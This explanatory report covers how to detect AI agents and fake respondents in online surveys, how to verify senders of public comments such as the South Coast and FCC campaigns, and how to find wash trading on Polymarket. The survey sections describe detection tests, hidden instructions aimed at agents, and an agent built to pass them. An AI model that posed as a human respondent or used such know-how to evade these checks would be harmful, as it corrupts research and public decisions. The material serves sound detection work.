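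| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

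The five tests caught the commercial agents every time they ran without human help. They also caught six agents that outside experts had designed without seeing the survey. They missed an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance, but that agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

If the tests catch every agent but also wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share of agents falls from 6.0% to 3.7% on Prolific and from 41% to about 40% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. The 2.4% is uncertain because it represents only five of 211 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%. It may also be slightly too low, because Zhang and colleagues used the same 211 people to choose the tests.

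Gordon's study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), was more reassuring. It recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Prolific's tool flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk but no more than 1% on any other platform. Retraction Watch reported the same pattern, with under 1% of about 4,800 responses flagged across 12 companies and 16% of 400 flagged on MTurk, but it apparently counted each sample as a company.

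The choice of platforms explains little of the gap. Both studies found MTurk much the worst, but their estimates differ for MTurk (41% versus 11% to 16%) and for the other platforms (6% to 20% versus 1% or less).

Most of the gap probably arises because the tests detect different things. Prolific's tool checks for signs that software is operating the browser, so a person who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT should pass. Zhang and colleagues' typing test flags some kinds of pasting and unusually few keystrokes, so some of those people would fail. On MTurk, 37 of the 41 respondents who failed any test had failed the typing test, and Xu and Malkin's results suggest that many people there paste answers from AI. MTurk probably has a sizeable minority of automated respondents and a larger group of people who rely heavily on AI. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

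Using five tests also flags more respondents than using one. Only 1.5% of Prolific's respondents failed the typing test, which is close to the rate in Gordon's study. Most of the rise to 6.0% with all five tests came from the one that used a hidden instruction.

Careless people could account for some of the remaining difference. The 211 people took the survey with a research assistant present. People at home can look up answers or paste text, so their false-positive rate may be well above 2.4%. Justin Sulik, one of Gordon's co-authors, estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform (Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*). Some of these careless answers, though not necessarily all, probably fail AI tests. Gordon's study recruited only people with high approval ratings, which may have kept out some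 of the most careless.

Gordon's low figures depend on how well Prolific's tool detects agents. In the company's validation test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that agents completed and none of the 124 people. With a sample that size, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 2.4%. The field results narrow this range, because a tool that flags at most 1% of respondents on a platform can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the people there.

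Sensitivity is less certain. The 125 surveys came from only five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times, and Prolific had built one of the five. Even if the five were a random sample of the kinds of agent in use, a tool that caught all of them could still miss up to 45% of kinds. If the tool catches only a tenth of the agents taking surveys and flags 1% of respondents, 10% of respondents could be agents.

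Gordon argues that the flagged respondents were mostly old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers showed poor comprehension and consistency. Three AI chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This is good evidence for Gordon's claim about the flagged respondents, but any AI agents the tool missed would have looked like unusually good participants.

### Which checks separate agents from people

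Prolific's validation test also compared its tool with six older methods. Gordon reports these results:

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's tool | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions only AI should answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

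Prolific was testing its own product, and the human participants were those with its highest approval ratings, so ordinary respondents might fail more often. The attention checks were still clearly weak. If 50 of 1,000 respondents were agents, the checks would flag 16 of the agents and 133 of the 950 people.

The same kind of check can give very different results depending on the agent and the wording. Questions that only AI should be able to answer did little better than chance in Prolific's test, and Westwood's agent passed nearly all of them. But Zhang and colleagues found that a set of several such questions was their second most effective test. *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (Martherus, Podkul and colleagues, 2025) also found them reliable in 100 runs of Operator, an early OpenAI agent. The study had no human comparison group, so it couldn't measure how many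 people the questions would have flagged.

Martherus's employer, the pollster Morning Consult, then searched a month of its interviews for the signs that had identified Operator and found them in about 0.01% of the interviews (Martherus, in *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?*). That figure is a minimum for one agent in 2025, not an estimate for agents in general.

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* compared nine agent set-ups, running each 40 times in January and February 2026. Three used models that anyone can download and run for the price of electricity, which weakens the argument that agents cost too much to be worth using. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. For example, one hidden instruction caught five set-ups on every run but never caught the other four.

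Combining that instruction with reCAPTCHA and a record of pasting would have caught all 360 runs. But it is easy to pick such a combination after seeing the results, and this one might flag many people. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026). Some may only have copied the question, or pasted something they had written elsewhere.

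Open-text answers separated the nine agents from 3,242 Prolific respondents better than timing or ratings did. This comparison measured how far each agent's average answer was from the human average, so it doesn't show how often a researcher would misjudge an individual respondent.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested whether detectors could identify individual AI respondents. They took human answers from three surveys that predate capable language models and had agents imitate particular respondents. Detectors that judged each answer separately did little better than chance. Wang and colleagues then looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as how much the answers varied in length and how many optional questions the respondent answered. With these patterns, a random agent scored as more suspicious than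 a random person 75% of the time, up from 61%.

The method is a real improvement, but it isn't accurate enough to justify excluding respondents. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of people, it catches 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. In a survey of 1,000 respondents, 50 of them agents, it would flag about 14 agents and 48 people.

Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, because of unusual patterns in response times. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) compared the data with those from a similar task that people had done offline, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but showed on video that agents could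 complete three typical experiments.

### Probability panels and opt-in panels

The organisers of a probability panel invite people at random from a list that covers the population, such as home addresses. Nobody can volunteer, so an operator cannot enrol a thousand agents. An invited person can still use AI or hand the survey to an agent, but that affects one response at a time. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes this distinction and adds that members of probability panels tend to take fewer surveys. It describes the risk from AI as almost nonexistent in face-to-face interviews.

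Opt-in and probability-based surveys gave very different results even when AI was not the main concern. In an opt-in poll, 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% of young Americans in Pew Research Center's probability-based survey, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. Probability-based surveys can also be skewed, because people who ignore the invitation may differ from those who accept it.

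Screening an opt-in sample afterwards doesn't reliably close the gap. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* applied three screens to the same 11,114 respondents in November 2024. Trap questions would have removed 18% of them, a commercial prescreening system 48%, and matching respondents to voter records 64%. Trap questions nearly eliminated "yea-saying", the habit of answering yes to everything, while voter matching made it worse despite removing the most respondents (Pew Research Center).

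Gordon's study found that opt-in panels which recruit and manage their own members gave better human data than opt-in marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers. This difference was several times larger than the effect of agents. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) puts the cost of each good respondent at $8.26 on the first kind and $74.43 on the second. Bradley runs Prolific, a panel of the first kind, so the comparison favours Bradley's own company.

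### A working order for researchers

1. Recruitment. A probability sample is the safest choice when a few dozen false responses could change a decision. Researchers who use an opt-in panel can ask how often it rechecks its members and how many surveys each has taken in the past month, and Westwood recommends treating panels that won't answer as high-risk.

2. Identity. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show government ID and a matching selfie, which makes it harder for one operator to open many accounts. It doesn't show who answers each survey, and 10.8% of Connect's respondents still failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

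3. Layered checks. A survey can combine checks that rely on different evidence, such as typing, hidden instructions and several open-ended questions. Researchers should choose the checks and cut-offs before seeing the results, and change them between surveys, because the only agent that escaped all of Zhang and colleagues' tests was built by someone who knew them.

4. A verified human control group. People whom the researchers have met should take the same survey, preferably at home on their own devices, so that they behave like other respondents. If none of 300 such people fail, the false-positive rate is probably below 1%. SSRS, a survey company, proposes a related method that uses a parallel probability sample to help find bad data in an opt-in one.

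5. Results with and without suspect cases. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people tested in person, but MTurk's average fell to 1.22 once they removed everyone who had failed a test. People who use AI in surveys presumably find it more acceptable, so the shift might be smaller on other subjects.

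Suppose 1,000 respondents complete the council's survey and 100 fail a check. Of those 100, 80 support the flats, compared with 450 of the other 900. Support is 53% if the council includes the respondents who failed and 50% if it excludes them.

If the control group shows that the checks wrongly flag 4% of people, about 38 of the 100 are real residents. Assuming the checks missed no agents, support among real residents could be between 49.9% (if only 18 of the 38 are supporters) and 52.0% (if all 38 are). Sampling error would widen that range, so the council could say residents are about evenly divided but not that a majority supports the flats.

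## Checking who sent public comments

A council doesn't choose who responds to an open consultation, as it would with a survey. It receives a text, a name and perhaps an address, and can then ask a sample of the named people whether the comments are theirs. An air quality agency in California tried this and learned almost nothing, mostly for reasons that other agencies could avoid.

### The South Coast emails

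The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Over 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived before the vote. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

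Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He had hired CiviClick, which sells mass advocacy software, to run it. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people in the region. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid.

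Agency staff noticed that one email thanked the executive director for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted, and that several others carried different people's names but came from a single CiviClick address. Neither clue proves much, because a careless template writer can thank the wrong person, and advocacy software may send everybody's messages through one address.

The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the named senders and asked whether they had sent the comment or authorised somebody else to send it. Five people replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. The agency said this was too little information to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

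Early reports assumed that AI had written the emails because CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, but he confirmed to Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. In a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, Klink said the campaign needed "real emails from real voters", which implies that the people named had agreed. Whether those people consented matters more for counting participants than whether a model wrote the emails.

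### How little five replies can show

Three denials out of five is 60%. If the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% interval for the fabricated share would run from about 15% to 95%. Three or more denials would occur only about one time in forty if the true share were 15%, as would three or fewer if it were 95%.

But the five were the 3% of people who answered, not a random sample. Let *n* be the number contacted, *d* the number who deny sending the comment and *c* the number who confirm it. The fabricated share of those contacted is between *d*/*n*, if everyone who didn't answer sent their comment, and (*n* − *c*)/*n*, if none of them did. Here the range is 3/172 to 170/172, or 2% to 99%.

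Missing replies could bias the result in either direction. Someone who discovers a letter sent in her name may be more likely to reply than someone who sent one and forgot about it, but nobody replies from an invented address. Many people would also ignore an unexpected email from a government cybersecurity team because it looks like a scam.

A bigger mailing would not have fixed this, because the agency would still have known nothing about the 97% who didn't reply. A margin of error of five percentage points requires about 385 completed replies from a random sample (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² is just over 384). At South Coast's response rate, the agency would have had to contact some 13,200 people to get that many, about two-thirds of all the senders.

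Persistent follow-up with a few of the people who hadn't answered would have been more useful than thousands of emails. Staff could have picked 40 of the 167 at random and telephoned or visited until all 40 had answered. If 20 of them had denied sending anything, the estimate for the 172 would have been (3 + 0.5 × 167) / 172, or about 50%, with a margin of roughly 15 points.

Even then, the result would describe all 20,000 comments only if the 172 were a random sample. According to Planning Magazine, staff examined language patterns and metadata before contacting anyone. If they chose the senders who looked most suspicious, the result would apply only to suspicious comments.

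### The Bay Area emails and the calls for an investigation

Reporters had more success checking who sent the comments in a smaller campaign. In 2025, board members of the Bay Area Air District, which covers the San Francisco region, received emails opposing air quality rules. Sierra Club (2026) attributes the emails to the Common Sense Coalition, which is backed by a business group whose members include Chevron. The coalition used Speak4, another advocacy platform that advertises its AI. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they did not send the emails under their names.

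The campaign involved "dozens" of comments, according to an opinion piece on ArcaMax. If there were between 30 and 90, the ten make up at least 11% to 33% of them, since other people may not have been asked. With so few comments, an agency could contact everybody. In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered a similar problem by replying to emails that supported a gas pipeline. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too.

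The Sierra Club campaigned for the rules in both California cases, so its description of the cases as AI astroturfing is one side's account. The group and 22 state and local officials have asked the state's Attorney General and several district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Nobody had opened a formal investigation of the South Coast emails by mid-March 2026.

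Groups that supported the South Coast rules have built a database, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can look themselves up. It attributes most of the comments to CiviClick and a second firm, Swing Strategies. The database could help identify more victims, but it can't show what share of the comments were fabricated, because people who find a comment they did send have no reason to report it.

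California's legislature passed SB 1159, the state's new law on AI in public engagement, with no votes against it in the final roll calls listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The law bans using AI to fake a person's participation. If Clevinger is right that the campaign used no AI, the ban might not have covered the South Coast emails even if every name on them was false, though other laws on impersonation might have.

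### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

The best-documented case of fake public comments predates capable language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The agency received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that about 18 million of them were fake.

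| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | Just under 2 million | Not established |

The breakdown comes from Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* According to WNKY's *NY AG*, the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its share, or about 50 cents a comment. The same campaign sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

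The money went to lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details for marketers. James said they had lured people to websites with freebies, taken their identities and fabricated their responses (quoted in WBFO, 2021). There was no evidence that the internet providers knew, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million (Law Street Media, *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*), and three more paid $615,000 in 2023.

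Investigators learned most of this from those who supplied the comments. James's office could demand the firms' emails, invoices and data, which showed that they had filed comments for people who never agreed to them. The student had used software to file comments under invented names. Analyzing the comments' wording could not have shown who had consented, so an agency that cannot legally demand records has to ask the people named as senders.

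The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, randomly sampled comments that ten agencies had received between 2013 and 2017 and emailed more than 10,000 people listed as the commenters two questions about whether the comment was theirs. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), the share who confirmed that they had made the comment ranged from 48% to 87% depending on the agency, and the share who said they had not ranged from 5% to 30%. The margins of error were nine percentage points or less. The samples covered only comments with an email address, and at eight of the ten agencies most comments had none.

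According to GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), 63% of respondents on net neutrality confirmed their comment, 24% denied it and 13% couldn't remember. That 24% is far below James's figure of about 82% (18 million out of 22 million).

Both results could be right. James's figures imply 18 fake comments for every four genuine ones, but GAO received only 24 denials for every 63 confirmations. The two ratios could differ this much if genuine commenters were about 12 times as likely to answer GAO's email as the people, real or invented, named on fake comments. Many of the invented names presumably had invented addresses. The comparison is rough because GAO surveyed only comments with email addresses, but it suggests that a survey sent to the addresses on comments can miss most of the fabrication, even with a large random sample.

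The two fake campaigns were similar in size, and together they made a lopsided docket look fairly even. According to GAO, about 13 million comments opposed repeal and 9 million supported it. Without the student's comments, about 5.3 million remain opposed, and without the industry's, about half a million remain in support. The totals are rounded, so the half million is very uncertain, but opponents would outnumber supporters several times over even if every fake comment of unknown origin had opposed repeal.

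### A counter that anyone could raise

An agency's comment total may also be wrong before it checks who sent the comments. Most federal agencies collect comments through regulations.gov, which displays the number received on each docket, the public file for a proposed rule. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people or organisations it represented. The form accepted any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total.

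The question was useful because one file might hold a petition with 5,000 signatures, but nothing checked the answer. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report that they tested it on a Bureau of Land Management docket and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. Six days later it changed the label to explain that the total includes unpublished comments, but it has not corrected the old totals.

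| Subject of the docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public land (the test docket) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the test |
| Rules for federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflated entries |
| Maintenance order for one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated entry |
| Paying copyright royalties online | 91,510 | 0 | Probably an inflated entry |
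| Definition of protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one example of each mass letter |

News reports cited half a million comments on the grants rules as a measure of public interest. The posted count was about 165,000, a third of that number but still very high.

Marcum and Haddad also compared the two totals for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most matched closely, so a large gap is unusual enough to investigate, though it doesn't prove tampering. For the docket in the last row, the Environmental Protection Agency had posted 47 records that each stood for a mass campaign, which probably explains most of the difference.

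### A procedure for agencies

If the town council's website reports 2,600 comments on the four-storey flats, the council could use these six steps to estimate how many of the comments came from the people named as their senders.

1. Validate the counter. The council compares the total with the files it holds. It finds 2,000 separate submissions, one of which claimed to speak for 601 people and attached no names. The council counts that one as a single comment until its sender supplies a list.

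2. Group duplicates and campaigns. Software that matches shared passages finds 1,200 letters from one campaign. Agents can word each letter differently, so the council also looks for batches that arrived together or through the same service. It should store the time and network address with each comment. Federal agencies have not been able to do this, because the network data they collect can't be linked to particular comments, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO Recommends Improvements For Comments on Proposed Federal Agency Rules*. Belonging to a group doesn't make a comment fake.

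3. Sample named senders. The council draws 200 names at random from the campaign and 200 from the other 800 comments. Sampling the groups separately keeps a problem in one from hiding in the average.

4. Contact them by a separate channel. Whoever invented a comment may control the email address on it, and an agent can answer "yes" from that address. The council writes to the postal address on the electoral register or looks up a phone number itself. It encloses the comment and offers four answers: I sent it, I authorised somebody to send it, I did neither, or I can't remember. It should ask within weeks, while people still remember.

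5. Follow up the people who don't reply. The council sends two reminders, then telephones or visits. If it can't afford to pursue everybody, it pursues a random subset and gives their answers extra weight. It reports letters returned from addresses that don't exist as a separate group.

6. Publish the result with its uncertainty. The council states how many people it contacted, how many answered and what it assumed about the rest.

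Say the replies come out like this, with the first two answers combined as "confirmed":

| | Campaign letters | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,200 | 800 |
| Sampled | 200 | 200 |
| Confirmed | 90 | 152 |
| Denied | 45 | 4 |
| Couldn't remember | 15 | 4 |
| No reply | 50 | 40 |

Among people who replied, 30% of those asked about campaign letters and 2.5% of those asked about other comments denied sending them. Weighting the groups by size gives an estimate that 19% of all comments were fabricated, with a margin of about 4.5 points. This assumes that people who didn't reply resemble those who did. Without that assumption, the fabricated share of the samples could be from 14%, counting only the denials, to 43%, counting everyone who didn't confirm. The council should publish both ranges. It can say that at least 57% of the comments appear to be genuine, and that nearly all the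 confirmed fabrication is in one campaign.

The council should not delete the campaign's letters on this evidence, since twice as many people confirmed them as denied them. It could ask the organiser for records of consent and let anyone whose name was misused have the letter removed.

### Substance and volume in US law

Federal agencies can avoid part of the problem because US law doesn't require them to count commenters. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to let interested people submit "data, views, or arguments" and to consider the relevant material. Courts expect a response to any comment that raises a significant issue, however many people raised it. The FCC, for example, repealed its net neutrality rules although most of the comments it received opposed the repeal. The Act also doesn't require commenters to identify themselves, so agencies have no duty to verify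 who they are, as GAO explained in a report quoted by Federal Times (2019).

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) issued its advice on mass and fake comments in June 2021. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) tells agencies to use software that groups identical comments, and to include all of them in any published total even if they post only one example. Where feasible, agencies should flag comments they know to be computer-generated, and they should consider tools such as reCAPTCHA. People who find a comment falsely filed in their name should be able to have it removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. An agency that relies on such a comment's content should keep an anonymous version in the docket and say so.

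None of this helps an agency estimate the number of fakes, and the advice left open how much weight the number of comments should have. Three of the Conference's senior fellows attached statements on that question. Richard Pierce blamed the whole problem on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a popular vote, and argued that the number of comments on each side should never be a factor. As long as people think the number matters, companies with money at stake will pay for comments. Randolph May largely agreed, and said the flood of form comments in 2017 had made the FCC's search system nearly useless for finding substantive ones.

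Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking isn't a vote but thought Pierce's position discarded too much. The Act mentions "views" as well as data, and many rules depend on values, such as how to balance recreation against mining on public land. In Mendelson's example, the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones on the Great Lakes in the early 2000s and had to abandon them because it hadn't realized how strongly people would object. On this view, a large number of comments is a "yellow flag" that should prompt an agency to find out what people think and why.

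Mendelson's position seems closer to how officials behave, but it makes sender checks much more important. An agency that follows Pierce can ignore fake volume, apart from the work of sorting it. If an agency treats volume as a warning sign, anyone can raise a false alarm for 50 cents a comment, or less with AI agents. Mendelson's remedy, contacting the communities concerned, would still work because it relies on the agency's own enquiries, not the count.

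Very large dockets are also becoming more common. Marcum and Paine (2026) found in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that regulations.gov published an average of about 279,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few dockets account for much of the total. On 26 October 2026, ACUS asked for public comments on how agencies process such comments, which gives it a chance to update advice that predates ChatGPT.

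### Petitions and consultations elsewhere

Petitions depend on how many people sign, so their organisers have had to think harder about who is signing. The British Parliament's website asks for a name, email address and postcode, and counts a signature only after the signer clicks an emailed link. In 2016 officials removed about 77,000 signatures from a petition for a second referendum on European Union membership, which had over three million at the time. One clue was that some 39,000 signatures were listed as coming from Vatican City, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. The emailed link hadn't stopped these signatures, but the site published totals by place, so anybody could compare a place's total with its population.

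A European citizens' initiative needs a million valid signatures before the European Commission must consider its proposal. Signers give more personal details than on the British site, including an identity number in some countries. National authorities then have three months to verify the signatures, and the law lets them check a random sample. This is close to the procedure above, except that the authorities check signers against official records and don't need to wait for replies.

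Even when respondents' identities have been checked, they may not represent the wider population. In 2018 the European Commission's consultation on seasonal clock changes drew 4.6 million responses, of which 84% favoured ending the changes. About 70% of the responses came from Germany, which had about a sixth of the EU's population. The Commission published the breakdown by country, so readers could see that the 84% figure mostly reflected the views of Germans who chose to respond.

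Delegated comments are also beginning to complicate planning consultations. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing projects, then automatically sends it to every project under review. The person is real and has agreed to this, so a sender check would confirm each comment. A council that wants to know what neighbours think would also have to ask where the sender lives.

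### Identity checks, anonymity and access

South Coast is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. Checks before submission would reduce fake comments, but each kind of check also turns away some real people.

| Check | Who can still get past it | Who may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode or ZIP code | Anyone with a list of addresses | Almost nobody |
| Link sent to an email address | Anyone who controls many addresses | People who rarely use email |
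| Code posted to a home address | Operators who pay residents for their codes | People who have just moved or who comment on the last day |
| Login with government ID | Operators who pay people to log in | People without documents, and people who fear being identified |

Asking commenters for a ZIP code is one of the lightest checks. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to taking comments online and in person, told Planning Magazine that it avoids the privacy worries that put some people off. But it would do little against a campaign that already has a list of voters, as both California campaigns probably did. It is more useful for sorting real comments by neighbourhood.

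Anonymity allows comments from people who might otherwise stay silent, such as a refinery worker who knows that a filter is broken or a tenant whose landlord wants the flats. Federal agencies told GAO that they suspected identity checks would discourage people from commenting, and some accept anonymous comments. The agencies were describing an expectation, not a measurement, but the people deterred would be those with the most to lose. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This would work if commenters trusted the agency to keep their identities separate from their comments. A personhood credential would remove the need for that trust, though few people have one.

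Online participation can already exclude people who can't afford good devices, rural residents without broadband, some disabled people and those with limited English, according to ACUS's advice on virtual meetings, which Fois (2024) attached to a letter to the White House budget office. Any extra screen or document check is likely to be hardest for the same groups. A consultation could then have fewer fake comments but be less representative than before.

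Checking a sample afterwards avoids much of this. Everyone can still comment in a few minutes, and only a few hundred people have to answer a letter. The check needs contact details, but the council could make them optional and explain that it will read every comment and include only those with contact details in its headcount. The refinery worker can then report the broken filter without giving a name, and the council can send an inspector. She won't be included in the headcount, but she probably cares more about the filter.

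## Separating real demand from manufactured activity in markets

The test for real demand in a market is whether ownership, risk or money passed between independent parties. An automated trade can meet this test. Someone who sets an app to buy $50 of shares every Monday owns those shares and loses money if they fall. Two friends who sell one share back and forth by hand create no demand. A council checking its comments needs a different test, because it wants to know whether a person sent each one.

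In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the investing app Public now lets customers use AI agents to trade these contracts through Kalshi, a US exchange. The customers' money is at risk, so the demand is real even if an agent picked the trade. In the benchmark *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models chose their own trades every 15 to 45 minutes. Those trades can also win or lose money, but they are weak evidence of what any person believes.

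Wash trading means trading with oneself or an accomplice to create apparent volume. US law prohibits it, but high volume attracts customers, moves an exchange up the rankings and sometimes earns rewards.

### Four accounts and one contract

Suppose one operator controls accounts A, B, C and D. A holds 1,000 contracts priced at 50 cents each, and B, C and D each hold $500 in cash.

| Trade | Total volume so far | Who holds the contracts |
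|---|---|---|
| A sells to B | 1,000 | B |
| B sells to C | 2,000 | C |
| C sells to D | 3,000 | D |
| D sells to A | 4,000 | A |

After one round, the exchange has recorded 4,000 contracts and $2,000 of trading, and every account has exactly what it started with. After 100 rounds, the volume is 400,000 contracts and $200,000, but open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, is still 1,000. Open interest is harder to inflate because each extra contract ties up money until somebody closes the position or the event is decided. Fees also help deter this trading. With a 1% charge on each trade, the 100 rounds would cost $2,000 instead of nothing.

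Victor and Weintraud's *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) looks for closed loops, which are sets of trades that leave every trader's position unchanged. This method can miss wash trades when an outsider interrupts the loop. Suppose A sells 1,000 contracts to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them to D, who plans to sell them back to A. If a stranger's order arrives first and buys the contracts from D, A is left with 1,000 fewer contracts, so the loop never closes and the search misses all three wash trades.

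### A quarter of Polymarket's volume

Researchers at Columbia University developed a method that doesn't need closed loops. In November 2025 they released an estimate for Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. The January version, by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, covers 67.7 million trades up to 12 October 2025. It works in three steps:

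1. Each wallet (the blockchain equivalent of an account) gets a starting score, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. Dropping to 0.5% of the largest position counts as closing it.
2. The wallet's new score is half its starting score plus half the average score of the wallets it traded with, weighted by volume. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.
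3. The method flags a trade if both wallets score above a cut-off. It chooses a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, so that the flagged wallets trade as little as possible with everyone else.

In the circle above, all four accounts start with a score of 1 and trade only with one another, so their scores stay at 1. An honest market maker, which earns money by constantly buying and selling, may also start at 1. If its customers' scores average 0.2, its own score falls to 0.6 and the method does not flag it.

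Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24% of all the shares (individual contracts) ever traded on Polymarket as suspected manufactured trading. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. Their method flagged 45% of sports volume but only 3% of cryptocurrency volume. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, and some users expected it to reward active wallets with a new cryptocurrency.

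These shares are measured in contracts, not dollars, and the two measures can differ greatly. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts worth only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of those contracts. Trading contracts that cost a fraction of a cent is the cheapest way to create volume. In another market, 16 wallets passed the same 95 contracts, worth about $94, along a chain of 985 trades, creating more than 93,000 contracts of volume.

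Nobody knows which trades were wash trades, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for groups of wallets with other signs of a common owner, such as similar names or direct transfers of money between them. They then checked how much of the trading inside each group the two methods flagged.

| Group | Wallets | Contracts traded | Flagged by the Columbia method | Flagged by the closed-loop method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
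| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7 million | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| zhongxin | 492 | 517.1 million | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9 million | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1 million | 0.0% | 30.0% |

Counting wallets as people can mislead, because the Lander group alone accounts for about 8% of wallets in the data. The last two groups show how wash trading can escape detection by the Columbia method. The monasa wallet always held at least 3,000 contracts while it traded, so it rarely counted as closing a position. Some TwoTrade wallets failed to close their positions, often because an outside trader interrupted, which lowered the whole group's scores. The fall in detected wash trading in mid-2025 could therefore mean that wash trading declined or that wash traders changed tactics.

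The table can't give an overall miss rate, because the researchers found some groups by starting from suspicious wallets. The method also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 US presidential race, because no cut-off separated suspicious wallets from the rest. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of volume in the presidential market. The 24% figure also depends on the cut-off, falling to 18% with a fixed cut-off of 0.99 and rising to 29% with one of 0.9.

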